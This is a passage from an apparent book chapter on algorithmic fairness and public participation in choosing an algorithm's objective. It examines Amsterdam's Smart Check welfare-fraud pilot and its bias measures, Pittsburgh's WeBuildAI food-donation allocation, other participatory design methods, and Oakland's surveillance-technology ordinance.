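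Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together and published their findings in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave them its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law barred it from releasing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The journalists note in their account of their methods, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, though the substance was the same.

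### What Smart Check predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators can request bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

Smart Check scored new applications and was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, but it did not decide who got benefits. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flagged application, a second would investigate if necessary, and a third would decide.

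The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a problem in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much assistance has to repay the excess. Officials projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

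The target variable was whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The developers took this label from 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients, so it recorded what city employees had concluded about people the city already suspected. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The label also did not separate lies from mistakes. Dutch social security law treats any failure to report required information as fraud, whether someone forgot a form or hid a bank account.

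More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. Because the records depended on caseworkers' decisions, they could not show how many errors caseworkers had missed among the people they did not flag. Sennay Ghebreab, who leads the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, one of the groups the city consulted, also warned that if caseworkers had wrongly judged one ethnic group more often, the model could learn to do the same.

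### Safeguards before the pilot

The final model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each feature so that staff can see what raised a score. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

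To test for bias, the city had to decide which errors mattered. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
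| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

It could not have equalised everything. For any group, let $p$ be the share of applications that warrant investigation, $s$ the share flagged, FPR the third measure and FDR the fourth. Then

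$$(1-p)\times\text{FPR} = s\times\text{FDR},$$

because both sides equal the share of all applicants who are wrongly flagged. If two groups had the same $s$, FPR and FDR, they would also need the same $p$, unless the model never flagged anyone wrongly. The figures in the table imply that $p$ was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports conclude that improving one measure always worsens another. That is too strong, since a better model can sometimes improve several at once, but no imperfect model could have made these two groups equal on all of them.

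The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city then tested its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

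To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. Suppose the data contain 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them investigation-worthy. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have 50 investigation-worthy cases. The remaining cases get the opposite adjustment, so each group still totals 100. Features that reveal nationality then become less useful for predicting the label.

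In tests, this nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities, and the city estimated that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Men remained at a disadvantage, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran from April to August 2023. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) reports from the city's final evaluation that Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408. The application form told people about the algorithm and let them opt out. Nobody did, but this is weak evidence of consent, because someone who needs money for food may worry that opting out will look suspicious. Staff completed a six-question checklist before passing on a flagged application, so that they would not simply trust the score.

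| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model in tests | Reweighted model in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex wrongly flagged more often | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was barely more likely than caseworkers to find a real problem. But the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reported that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives. Neither comparison is strong, because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot and the city had no caseworker decisions on the same applications.

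The model flagged too many people, probably because the cut-off score of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. The developers had trained it on a group in which more than half were investigation-worthy. A higher cut-off would have reduced wrongful flags, but the low cut-off does not explain why the bias changed direction.

Lighthouse Reports did not find a definite cause for that. One plausible explanation is that the correction was too strong. Reweighting lowered the scores of people with non-Western nationalities relative to others, to offset a pattern in the old investigations. If that pattern was weaker among the people who applied in 2023, the same correction would have biased the scores against Dutch applicants. Nobody had reweighted the data by sex, but changing how much each feature counts can also change women's scores. The journalists found that the pilot model was more likely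 to wrongly flag applicants with children, which could have contributed if more of those parents were women.

Chance may also have contributed to the gap. Suppose 250 of the 408 flags were wrong and half the applicants were women. A 22% gap would then mean that about 137 women and 113 men were wrongly flagged, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. This may be why the city called its bias analysis inconclusive.

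### What the Participation Council was asked

Officials first presented Smart Check to the Participation Council in late 2021, about two years after design work began. They explained its purpose, data, features and bias analysis, and how it would change staff's work, then asked for formal advice on whether to use it. The Council could therefore advise against using it at all, which a survey about which features to include would not have allowed.

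Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, said that members wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" Two more meetings did not persuade them. In its advice of March 2022, the Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It gave three main reasons:

- Treating year of birth and certain other facts as signs of fraud was discriminatory.
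- Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

The second objection depends on what the model was supposed to find. If 3% of the pilot's applicants, or about 47 people, had committed fraud, at least 361 of the 408 flags would have been for people who had not. If the city was also looking for honest mistakes that lead to debt, it was using fraud investigators for a problem that a phone call about the form might have solved.

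The developers removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. They did not accept the Council's conclusion. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. The Council's members had reason to worry, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after falsely accusing tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The Council stopped engaging with the project after six months.

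Amsterdam's Participation Council, which the city had chosen to consult, objected to the premise in writing a year before the pilot, whereas in Allegheny County researchers documented families' objections only after the tool's launch. Elected city councillors in Amsterdam learned of the project even later than the Participation Council, in March 2023. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing them, not asking them to vote.

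### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination. He later told councillors that he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed "enormous bias". De Koning's team had wanted about one more year to refine it. Councillors backed the alderman's decision in April 2024.

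Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in the development phase and notes that the politicians' concerns matched the Participation Council's. But the Council had called for a halt 20 months earlier, and the city had carried on. The consultation led to changes in the features, but the city stopped the project because of the pilot's results. If the pilot had produced equal error rates, the city would probably have continued, even though the Council's objections on privacy and proportionality would have been just as strong.

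Another critic, Hans de Zwart, may have had more influence on the timing. A former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, he had advised the city informally for nearly two years. In early November 2023 he recommended ending Smart Check because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. He had also warned that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women.

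### Biased caseworkers or the wrong problem?

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that when an investigation finds nothing, the city may have "wrongly harassed people". The city's best argument for Smart Check was that caseworkers had their own biases, which nobody was correcting systematically. With a model, the city could at least measure the errors, adjust the model and test it again.

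Çapkurt, a legal scholar at Leiden University and vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, points out that nobody can ever exclude bias with certainty, so the question is how much is acceptable. The caseworkers would also have failed the alderman's standard, yet the city went back to them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that going back was also a decision, in favour of a process with known biases. Van der Vliet said the Council had always acknowledged that the old process discriminated.

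She and other advocates thought comparing the model with caseworkers missed the point, because both approaches started from suspicion of people asking for help. They wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for paperwork and officials' distrust. The city roughly estimated that Smart Check had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker and a colleague wondered whether that money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

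De Zwart suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply, which would be a different problem formulation. Such a system would also process personal data and make errors, but a person it wrongly picked out would receive an unnecessary offer of help rather than a visit from an investigator.

### Amsterdam since the pilot

The city has not revived Smart Check. When Bodaar was asked in March 2025 about using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, he answered, "Niente, zero, nada." In September 2025 the Algorithm Register listed the system as out of use, but the entry still described the advantages the city had expected before the pilot and included none of the pilot's results.

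Some of the critics' ideas have entered city policy. In 2024 Groot Wassink told councillors in the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen* that the city would treat a welfare application as a request for help, lower its fines and distinguish deliberate abuse more clearly from mistakes. It also planned a pilot that would add random checks to those based on suspicion. Random checks would show how often people make errors when nobody suspects them, which the Smart Check training data could not show. They could also reveal whether caseworkers suspect some groups too often. By June 2025 the city had postponed a promised report on human bias several times.

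City councillors abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, citing an evaluation that found the system was not working properly, according to the City of Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). The City of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) established a successor a year later. The new body can advise on policy at every stage, and the city must expressly consider advice that arrives on time, but the body cannot block a project. Former members of the old council cannot join, under a rule meant to bring in new people, so the new body starts without anyone who examined Smart Check as a member of the old one.

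The national debate continued in June 2026, when Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government (van Trigt, 2026, in *Amnesty International*). Four months later, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) described an internal analysis at the national benefits agency. The analysis had found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly.

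### Appeals against individual decisions

Narayanan argues that many harms from algorithms come from a lack of procedural protections. He mainly means explanations, appeals and other ways to contest an individual decision once a system is in use, rather than bias audits, impact assessments and consultation during design. Agencies resist procedural protections because they require staff, and agencies often automate to save staff time. Narayanan cites welfare fraud systems, including the Dutch one behind the childcare scandal, that accused people on flawed data with no chance to appeal. He does not dismiss consultation, and he wants public goals to reflect a considered compromise among the people affected.

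Smart Check supports part of this argument. Amsterdam carried out audits, impact assessments and a consultation, but its model still wrongly flagged people. An applicant flagged for an unusual number of addresses might have cleared this up quickly if someone had explained the flag and asked about it. Explanations also make appeals possible. Çapkurt describes a 2020 case in which the city of Eindhoven could not say why it had selected a resident's address for investigation, so the court could not judge whether the profiling respected the right to private life.

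But an appeal in Amsterdam would have come too late to prevent an investigation or a home visit, because applicants were flagged and investigated before any formal decision on their application. Çapkurt also thinks the European ban on decisions based solely on profiling probably did not cover Smart Check, because staff reviewed the flags. This review protected applicants from the score, but it may also have removed a legal right to challenge it.

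A woman whom Smart Check wrongly flagged could not have seen a pattern of unequal treatment from her own case, just as the hospital patients whom the spending model passed over could not. From 2021 to 2023, the city received 301 complaints about how its staff had treated people in welfare and related services, but since 2020 it had recorded only four that mentioned discrimination in their subject line. The city did not sort the complaints further, so the true number about discrimination may be higher. The city still learned far more about unequal treatment from its bias tests than from complaints.

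Benefit recipients seem to want more than appeals. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which uses Smart Check as an example, describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust in welfare AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it. A right of appeal could still help protect people who dislike the system, but it could only have corrected the city's suspicion of one applicant, not made the city look for people who were missing out on benefits instead.

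## Food donations in Pittsburgh and other methods for setting objectives with the public

Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council about two years after design work on Smart Check had begun. In Pittsburgh, researchers instead asked people without technical training to set an algorithm's objective. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year's work with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that collects surplus food from shops and other donors and sends it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations.

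Employees called dispatchers choose which organisation gets each donation, and volunteers deliver it. On a busy day, a dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place and often made the convenient choice, so 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to save dispatchers' time and spread the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against distance. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time but can leave poorer neighbourhoods with less.

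The algorithm predicts which organisation each participant would choose and counts these predicted choices as votes. Its target variable is the participants' own judgement, rather than a recorded event such as an arrest or a hospital bill.

### From pairwise choices to a model of each person

The charity emailed its contacts to find participants. The study had 23: the three employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six from donors and six volunteer drivers (a couple who took part together counted as one). The researchers paid them $10 an hour. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions.

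The researchers had already asked people connected with the charity what made an allocation fair. They kept the factors that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data. These were:

- the travel time from the donor;
- the number of people the organisation served;
- the poverty rate, typical income and access to fresh food in those people's neighbourhood;
- the weeks since the organisation's last donation, and its total over three months;
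- whether the food was a common type, such as bread, or a rarer one, such as meat.

In the first session, participants saw two made-up organisations at a time and chose which should get the donation. For example, one might be ten minutes away in a comfortable area and the other 35 minutes away in a poor one. Each participant made 40 to 50 such choices.

A program then estimated how much weight each person gave to each factor. Let $x$ and $y$ list the factors of two organisations, scaled from 0 to 1, and let $\beta_i$ be participant $i$'s weights. The model allows for some inconsistency by adding random variation to the value of each organisation. With the amount of variation that Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture by one of the system's designers, assumes,

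$$\Pr(i \text{ chooses } x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - y)\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose a volunteer's weights are 1.5 for poverty and −1 for travel time. An organisation with 0.6 for poverty and 0.5 for travel time is worth $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, and one with 0.2 and 0.1 is worth $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$. The volunteer would choose the first about 58% of the time, since $\Phi(0.2) \approx 0.58$. The program looks for the weights that best fit the choices the person actually made.

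In the second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules for the same factors. Those who continued then compared their rules with the model learned from their choices, without knowing which was which. Ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their written rules. On 50 new pairs, each learned model matched between 56% and 94% of its participant's answers.

The two methods could lead the same person to different priorities. One employee gave more weight to income and poverty when writing rules, but the pairwise choices reminded her of daily logistics and made her focus on travel time. She kept the learned model because she thought it more practical. A man from a recipient organisation kept his written rules, although they matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%, because he thought a policy should follow from principles, not from case-by-case choices.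 A model that predicts someone's answers more accurately therefore does not always better represent what that person wants.

### Counting the votes

All but one of the participants who were asked about voting power thought it should depend on people's roles. The researchers averaged their suggestions and divided each group's votes equally among its members.

| Group | Participants | Share of the vote | Share per participant |
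|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

One employee had about as much influence as five recipient organisations. Participants justified this by pointing out that staff ran the service and knew the most about it.

When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the organisations that could take it. The Borda count, a voting rule, then combines these rankings. If there are $m$ organisations, each ranking gives $m - k$ points to the organisation in place $k$.

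Suppose three organisations could take a crate of vegetables, there are 100 votes, and everyone within a group agrees.

| Group | First place (2 points) | Second place (1 point) | Third place (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 46 votes | Church pantry | After-school club | Shelter |
| Recipient organisations, 24 votes | Shelter | After-school club | Church pantry |
| Volunteers, 19 votes | After-school club | Shelter | Church pantry |
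| Donors, 11 votes | Shelter | Church pantry | After-school club |

The scores are:

- church pantry: $46 \times 2 + 11 \times 1 = 103$;
- after-school club: $46 \times 1 + 24 \times 1 + 19 \times 2 = 108$;
- shelter: $24 \times 2 + 19 \times 1 + 11 \times 2 = 89$.

The club comes first, although only the volunteers put it at the top.

The designers chose the Borda count partly because the votes are predictions and some will be wrong. According to Procaccia's informal version of the supporting theorem, errors in the predicted rankings are unlikely to reverse the order of two options if their true scores are far enough apart. The pantry and the club are only five points apart, so a few errors could easily change the result.

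The dispatcher sees the twelve highest-ranked organisations, with their scores and each group's average ranking, and makes the final decision. Almost all participants liked having a person in charge.

### The test on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its first choices with the dispatchers' decisions. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations to 100 if one gets them all.

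| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The more even distribution is weak evidence that the participants' priorities had an effect, because choosing organisations at random gave a Gini index of 32. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, because random choices would roughly match the poverty rates of all the organisations on the list, as the dispatchers' decisions did.

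The simulation left out organisations that were closed or did not take that type of food, but it could not test whether the others would have accepted the donation that day. It also did not compare the algorithm with one designed by staff alone, so it cannot show whether involving the other groups improved the allocations.

All the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer. One volunteer called it "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk" working it out alone. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned that some volunteers' models gave equal weight to need. An employee concluded that the charity probably heard mainly from the drivers who complained.

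Another volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food. She still called the algorithm fair, because everyone had helped to build it.

### What the charity adopted

Lee and colleagues planned to put the system into use next. Food Rescue Hero, the charity's software platform, later introduced a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits. The platform's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces the tool to work with Min Kyung Lee, who led the 2019 study, and another researcher. Food Rescue Hero was still developing the tool in October 2023, when it released a searchable map of recipients.

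Suggested Nonprofits removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then gives a higher rank to those that are nearby or have not had a donation for a while. Dispatchers still decide which organisation gets the food. Food Rescue Hero does not mention participants' models or a vote, so the charity seems to have kept the idea of a ranked list but not the method for setting its priorities.

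The tool also leaves out statistics on food insecurity, because the data are patchy across the areas the platform serves. This is a reasonable explanation, but distance and time since the last donation are also the two factors that staff weighted most heavily in 2019, while the other groups gave more equal weight to need. Whatever the reason, the ranking now resembles the staff's priorities more than those of the volunteer who had worried about them.

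It may still have helped organisations that dispatchers used to overlook. Ridge, the platform's director of partner success, reports in a later article, *People Over Algorithms*, that the number of donations to the quarter of sites receiving the fewest had doubled since the launch. But there was no comparison group, and sites selected because they had received unusually few donations would probably have received more later anyway.

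### Drawing the causes before choosing a target

The decision to build a ranking algorithm had already been made when the Pittsburgh participants began. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, propose involving people earlier. In community-based system dynamics, people who live with a problem work together to diagram its causes and learn to use the method themselves.

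The researchers begin with a causal loop diagram. An arrow marked plus means that two things rise and fall together, and an arrow marked minus means that one falls as the other rises. In their example of credit scores, payments raise a group's average score and defaults lower it. A higher score brings the group more loans, and so more borrowers. If those borrowers make more payments, the score rises again and the loop reinforces itself. If they default more often, the score falls and the loop limits itself.

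A second type of diagram shows what builds up over time, such as the number of borrowers, and what adds to it or reduces it. Once the group has put numbers on these flows, a computer can simulate the effects of different policies.

Martin and colleagues argue that Black patients who had used the US health system could probably have stopped designers from using spending as a proxy for health need. A patient might have drawn a diagram with an arrow from "no transport" to "fewer appointments" and another from "fewer appointments" to "lower spending".

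This is plausible, but Martin and colleagues did not test it. Their companion paper, *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020), cites uses of the method in maternal health, food supply and mental health. These suggest that communities can make such diagrams, but they do not show that the diagrams lead developers to choose better targets. The method gives people the most freedom to change the problem, because they could conclude that a bus service would help more than a score. But if they do want an algorithm, someone must still use the diagram to choose a target and express it as a column of data.

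### Two definitions side by side

*FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) is a simulator that shows how the choice of target affects who gets hired. The user defines a "good" employee twice, each time moving sliders to set how much five traits matter: memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and self-restraint. The simulator then trains a model on each definition.

Suppose one applicant scores 90 for memory and 50 for reasoning, and another scores 60 and 85. If memory counts for 80% and reasoning for 20%, the first applicant leads 82 to 65. Reversing the weights puts the second ahead, 80 to 58. The simulator makes this calculation for real people who took online cognitive tests. It draws 100 "good" employees at random from the top 15% and trains the model to find others like them.

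Charts then compare the two models' error rates and the gender, age, education and nationality of the people they select. Gala and colleagues report that different definitions often lead to very different selections. The charts could let people see who would gain and lose from a choice of target, as the simulations of kidney transplants did for an allocation rule.

The data don't include anyone's performance at work. The simulator calculates which employees are "good" from the same kind of test results that the model uses to find them, so high accuracy shows only that the model has recovered the weights the user chose. There is also no slider for a manager who values kindness to customers. Gala and colleagues suggest that employers could replace the traits with their own measures, such as sales or time to promotion. They leave user testing for later, so we don't yet know whether seeing the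 charts changes anyone's mind.

### People's own criteria for a credit model

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people without AI training what would make a credit-rating model fair. The model rated applicants' credit as good or bad, using a standard set of 1,000 German records. In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants first explained fairness in their own words, then used a prototype to turn their ideas into measures. When the prototype could not express an idea, the researchers wrote code for it during the session.

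The participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen used existing measures, eight combined several of them, six were new measures of the model's results, and 18 concerned how the model used its features. One participant wanted the model to recognise good credit equally often in unskilled workers and everyone else. With $Y$ for the recorded credit label and $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, this means

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}{=}\text{good} \mid Y{=}\text{good},\ \text{unskilled}) = \Pr(\hat{Y}{=}\text{good} \mid Y{=}\text{good},\ \text{other jobs}).$$

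An expert might not have checked this, because job type is not a legally protected trait. Only two of the 15 criteria that used existing measures concerned age or gender. The study shows that ordinary people can write precise tests and that their tests cover groups experts may overlook.

However, the participants could not change what the model predicted. If the records wrongly labelled some unskilled workers as bad credit risks, the comparison above would leave those workers out, and the model could still pass. More than half of the 18 criteria about features required the model to exclude certain features, which would not correct a faulty label either.

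### Preferences that researchers supplied

Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, offer a way to combine the preferences of several groups. For each person's circumstances $x$, possible action $a$ and outcome $o$, group $i$ gives a score $q_i$ between 0 and 1. A prediction model supplies the chance of each outcome, so the group's expected score for an action is

$$\sum_o \Pr(o \mid x, a)\, q_i(x, a, o).$$

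If a bank scores a loan 1 when the applicant repays and 0 otherwise, a 30% chance of repayment gives the loan an expected score of 0.3. A compromise rule then determines the action. The scores below are invented.

| | Full loan | Smaller loan | No loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Applicant | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Regulator | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Lowest score | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

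A rule that maximises the total picks the full loan, while a rule that protects the least satisfied group picks the smaller one. The framework tries several rules and selects the one that does best on a weighted list of measures, such as profit and equal treatment. Whoever sets those weights has a large influence on which groups get the outcome they prefer.

Vineis and colleagues tested the framework on loan records and on data from a home-visit programme for infants. Models that only predicted outcomes tended to be more accurate, while the compromise rules did better on equal treatment and used a wider range of actions. The researchers wrote the preferences of the bank, applicant, parent and other groups themselves and added random noise, so the tests show that the calculation works but do not show that it represents what any parent or loan applicant wants.

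The five methods leave different choices open.

| | What people can change | What is already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | The weight of each factor and each group | The use of a ranking and its eight factors |
| Martin and colleagues | The account of the problem and what to do about it | Possibly nothing |
| Gala and colleagues | The definition of a good employee | The five traits |
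| Luo and colleagues | The tests of fairness | The credit label |
| Vineis and colleagues | Each group's preferences, if anyone asks for them | The possible actions and outcomes |

### People who eat the food

No one took part in the Pittsburgh study as a recipient of the food. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually do not know how food rescue works, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. The researchers had interviewed some clients in earlier work, so clients may have influenced the list of factors, but they had no models or votes.

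Pantry staff may know their clients well, but they also have an interest in how much food their pantry receives. Even a client who doesn't understand the delivery system could say that raw vegetables are useless to someone without a kitchen, a problem that none of the eight factors covers.

The people who did take part were also an unusual group. All but one were white, and the 16 who completed a survey had an average household income of $65,700. Volunteers needed a car and free time. Lee and colleagues acknowledged these problems and planned to recruit clients and more people from minorities for the next version. The credit study had a similar weakness. It recruited through a university's networks, and 12 of its 18 participants had been approved for a loan before.

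Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) found in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* that designers often rely on stand-ins, including actors playing patients and teachers playing children. They also warn that a model of someone's preferences goes out of date. One researcher they interviewed said participants' priorities had changed a great deal by the end of the process, and compared modelling them to "trying to hit a moving target". In Pittsburgh, 13 participants retrained their models after writing their own rules, but a system that votes on people's behalf for years would need to keep asking them about their preferences.

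### Does a vote settle a disagreement?

In the vegetable example, the after-school club won under the Borda count with the participants' weights. If only first choices counted, the church pantry would win with 46 votes. If each group had 25 votes, the shelter would win the Borda count with 125 points, against 100 for the club and 75 for the pantry. The groups' preferences are the same in all three cases, so who gets the food depends on the voting rule and the weights.

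The result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose a second church pantry joins, slightly further away, and every group ranks it just behind the original. First place is now worth three points. The original pantry gets 203 points, the club 151, the shelter 143 and the new pantry 103. The original pantry has overtaken the club, although nobody has changed their mind about either. With hundreds of organisations on the list, adding one more would rarely change the result, but adding several similar ones could.

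Participants had some say in these rules. Five discussed the Borda count at a one-hour workshop, and later participants answered the same questions in interviews. Most liked it, but three found it hard to think of an alternative, so their approval is weak evidence that they would have chosen it.

The vote also left the disagreement about need and travel time unresolved. It combined the groups' rankings into a single score for each organisation, and the top twelve often included no group's first choice. Seven participants asked to see those first choices as well. The screen did show how each group had ranked an organisation, which a dispatcher working alone could not have known. Lee and colleagues suggest that where opinions are polarised, people may need to discuss the issue openly as well as vote.

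### How often participants decide anything

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) uses the example of a school-assignment algorithm to argue that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control. A parent can rank the schools on a list, but cannot use the ranking to say that the city should improve the local one. Similarly, the Pittsburgh participants could say which organisation should get a donation, but not whether organisations should claim donations themselves. Ridge argues that such a system would favour organisations with staff to watch for offers. That may be right, but small pantries had no chance to vote on the question.

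Most projects leave even less for the public to decide. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI, and interviewed 12 of the researchers who wrote them.

| What the project did | Papers out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let participants shape the user interface | 80 |
| Let project leaders choose the participants | 74 |
| Met the same participants more than once | 18 |
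| Involved participants in the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Took their input on the type of model, features, objective or thresholds | 8 |
| Involved community members throughout | 3 |
| Let participants rule out AI | 0 |

At most eight papers (10%) let participants influence the objective, because that category also covers influence on features and thresholds. Delgado and colleagues place most of the projects at the consultative end of a scale that builds on Arnstein's ladder.

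The researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed often wanted to do more but lacked time, money or their managers' support. One said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and thought this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree that some participation is always better than none, because a token exercise can replace a more serious one.

The survey covers computing research, so it may have missed work by public agencies and community groups. The last row is zero partly because the researchers looked for papers about projects that had designed an AI system. A project whose participants rejected AI at the start would probably not have produced such a paper.

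## Laws that require consultation before a system is adopted

Most of the researchers surveyed by Delgado and colleagues were free to choose an objective without involving the public, and they did so. Some laws limit that freedom for public agencies. How much such a law can affect the choice of target depends on whom the agency must consult, when, and about what, and on what happens if they object.

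### Oakland's commission and council

Oakland's law grew out of a dispute over the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance hub planned with the city's port. CityLab (2019) reported that emails had shown that its real purpose was to spy on protesters. The city scaled the project back, and in 2016 it set up a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission of citizen volunteers. The commission spent 18 months developing an ordinance, which the city council passed unanimously in May 2018, according to the City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2018).

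Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out the current procedure:

1. Before city staff seek money for a new surveillance technology or invite proposals from vendors, they notify the commission's chair, who puts the plan on the next agenda.
2. Before asking for approval, staff give the commission a draft policy for using the technology and an impact report. The report covers the purpose, the data, the "logic or algorithm used", possible bias and every alternative that staff considered, including those without technology.
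3. The commission has 90 days to recommend that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. If it misses the deadline, staff can go to the council anyway.
4. The council holds a public hearing. It can approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that civil rights are safe, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.
5. Staff report on the technology every year. If the council no longer finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, the city must stop using it.

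Pandey and Saxena compared Oakland's ordinance with practice in Detroit and Allegheny County, and credit Oakland with partly avoiding the problem of agencies recording objections without acting on them. One reason they give is that the ordinance contains "a binding no". That power belongs to the elected council, while the commission can only advise, so the commission's review is closer to a compulsory consultation than to a shared decision.

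The first step matters most for the choice of target, because it comes before a vendor has offered a finished product. If staff want software to predict where burglaries will happen, a commissioner who learns this at that stage can ask whose burglaries are missing from police records. The ordinance does not mention target variables, but a full account of the algorithm would have to name the target variable, and the impact report is public.

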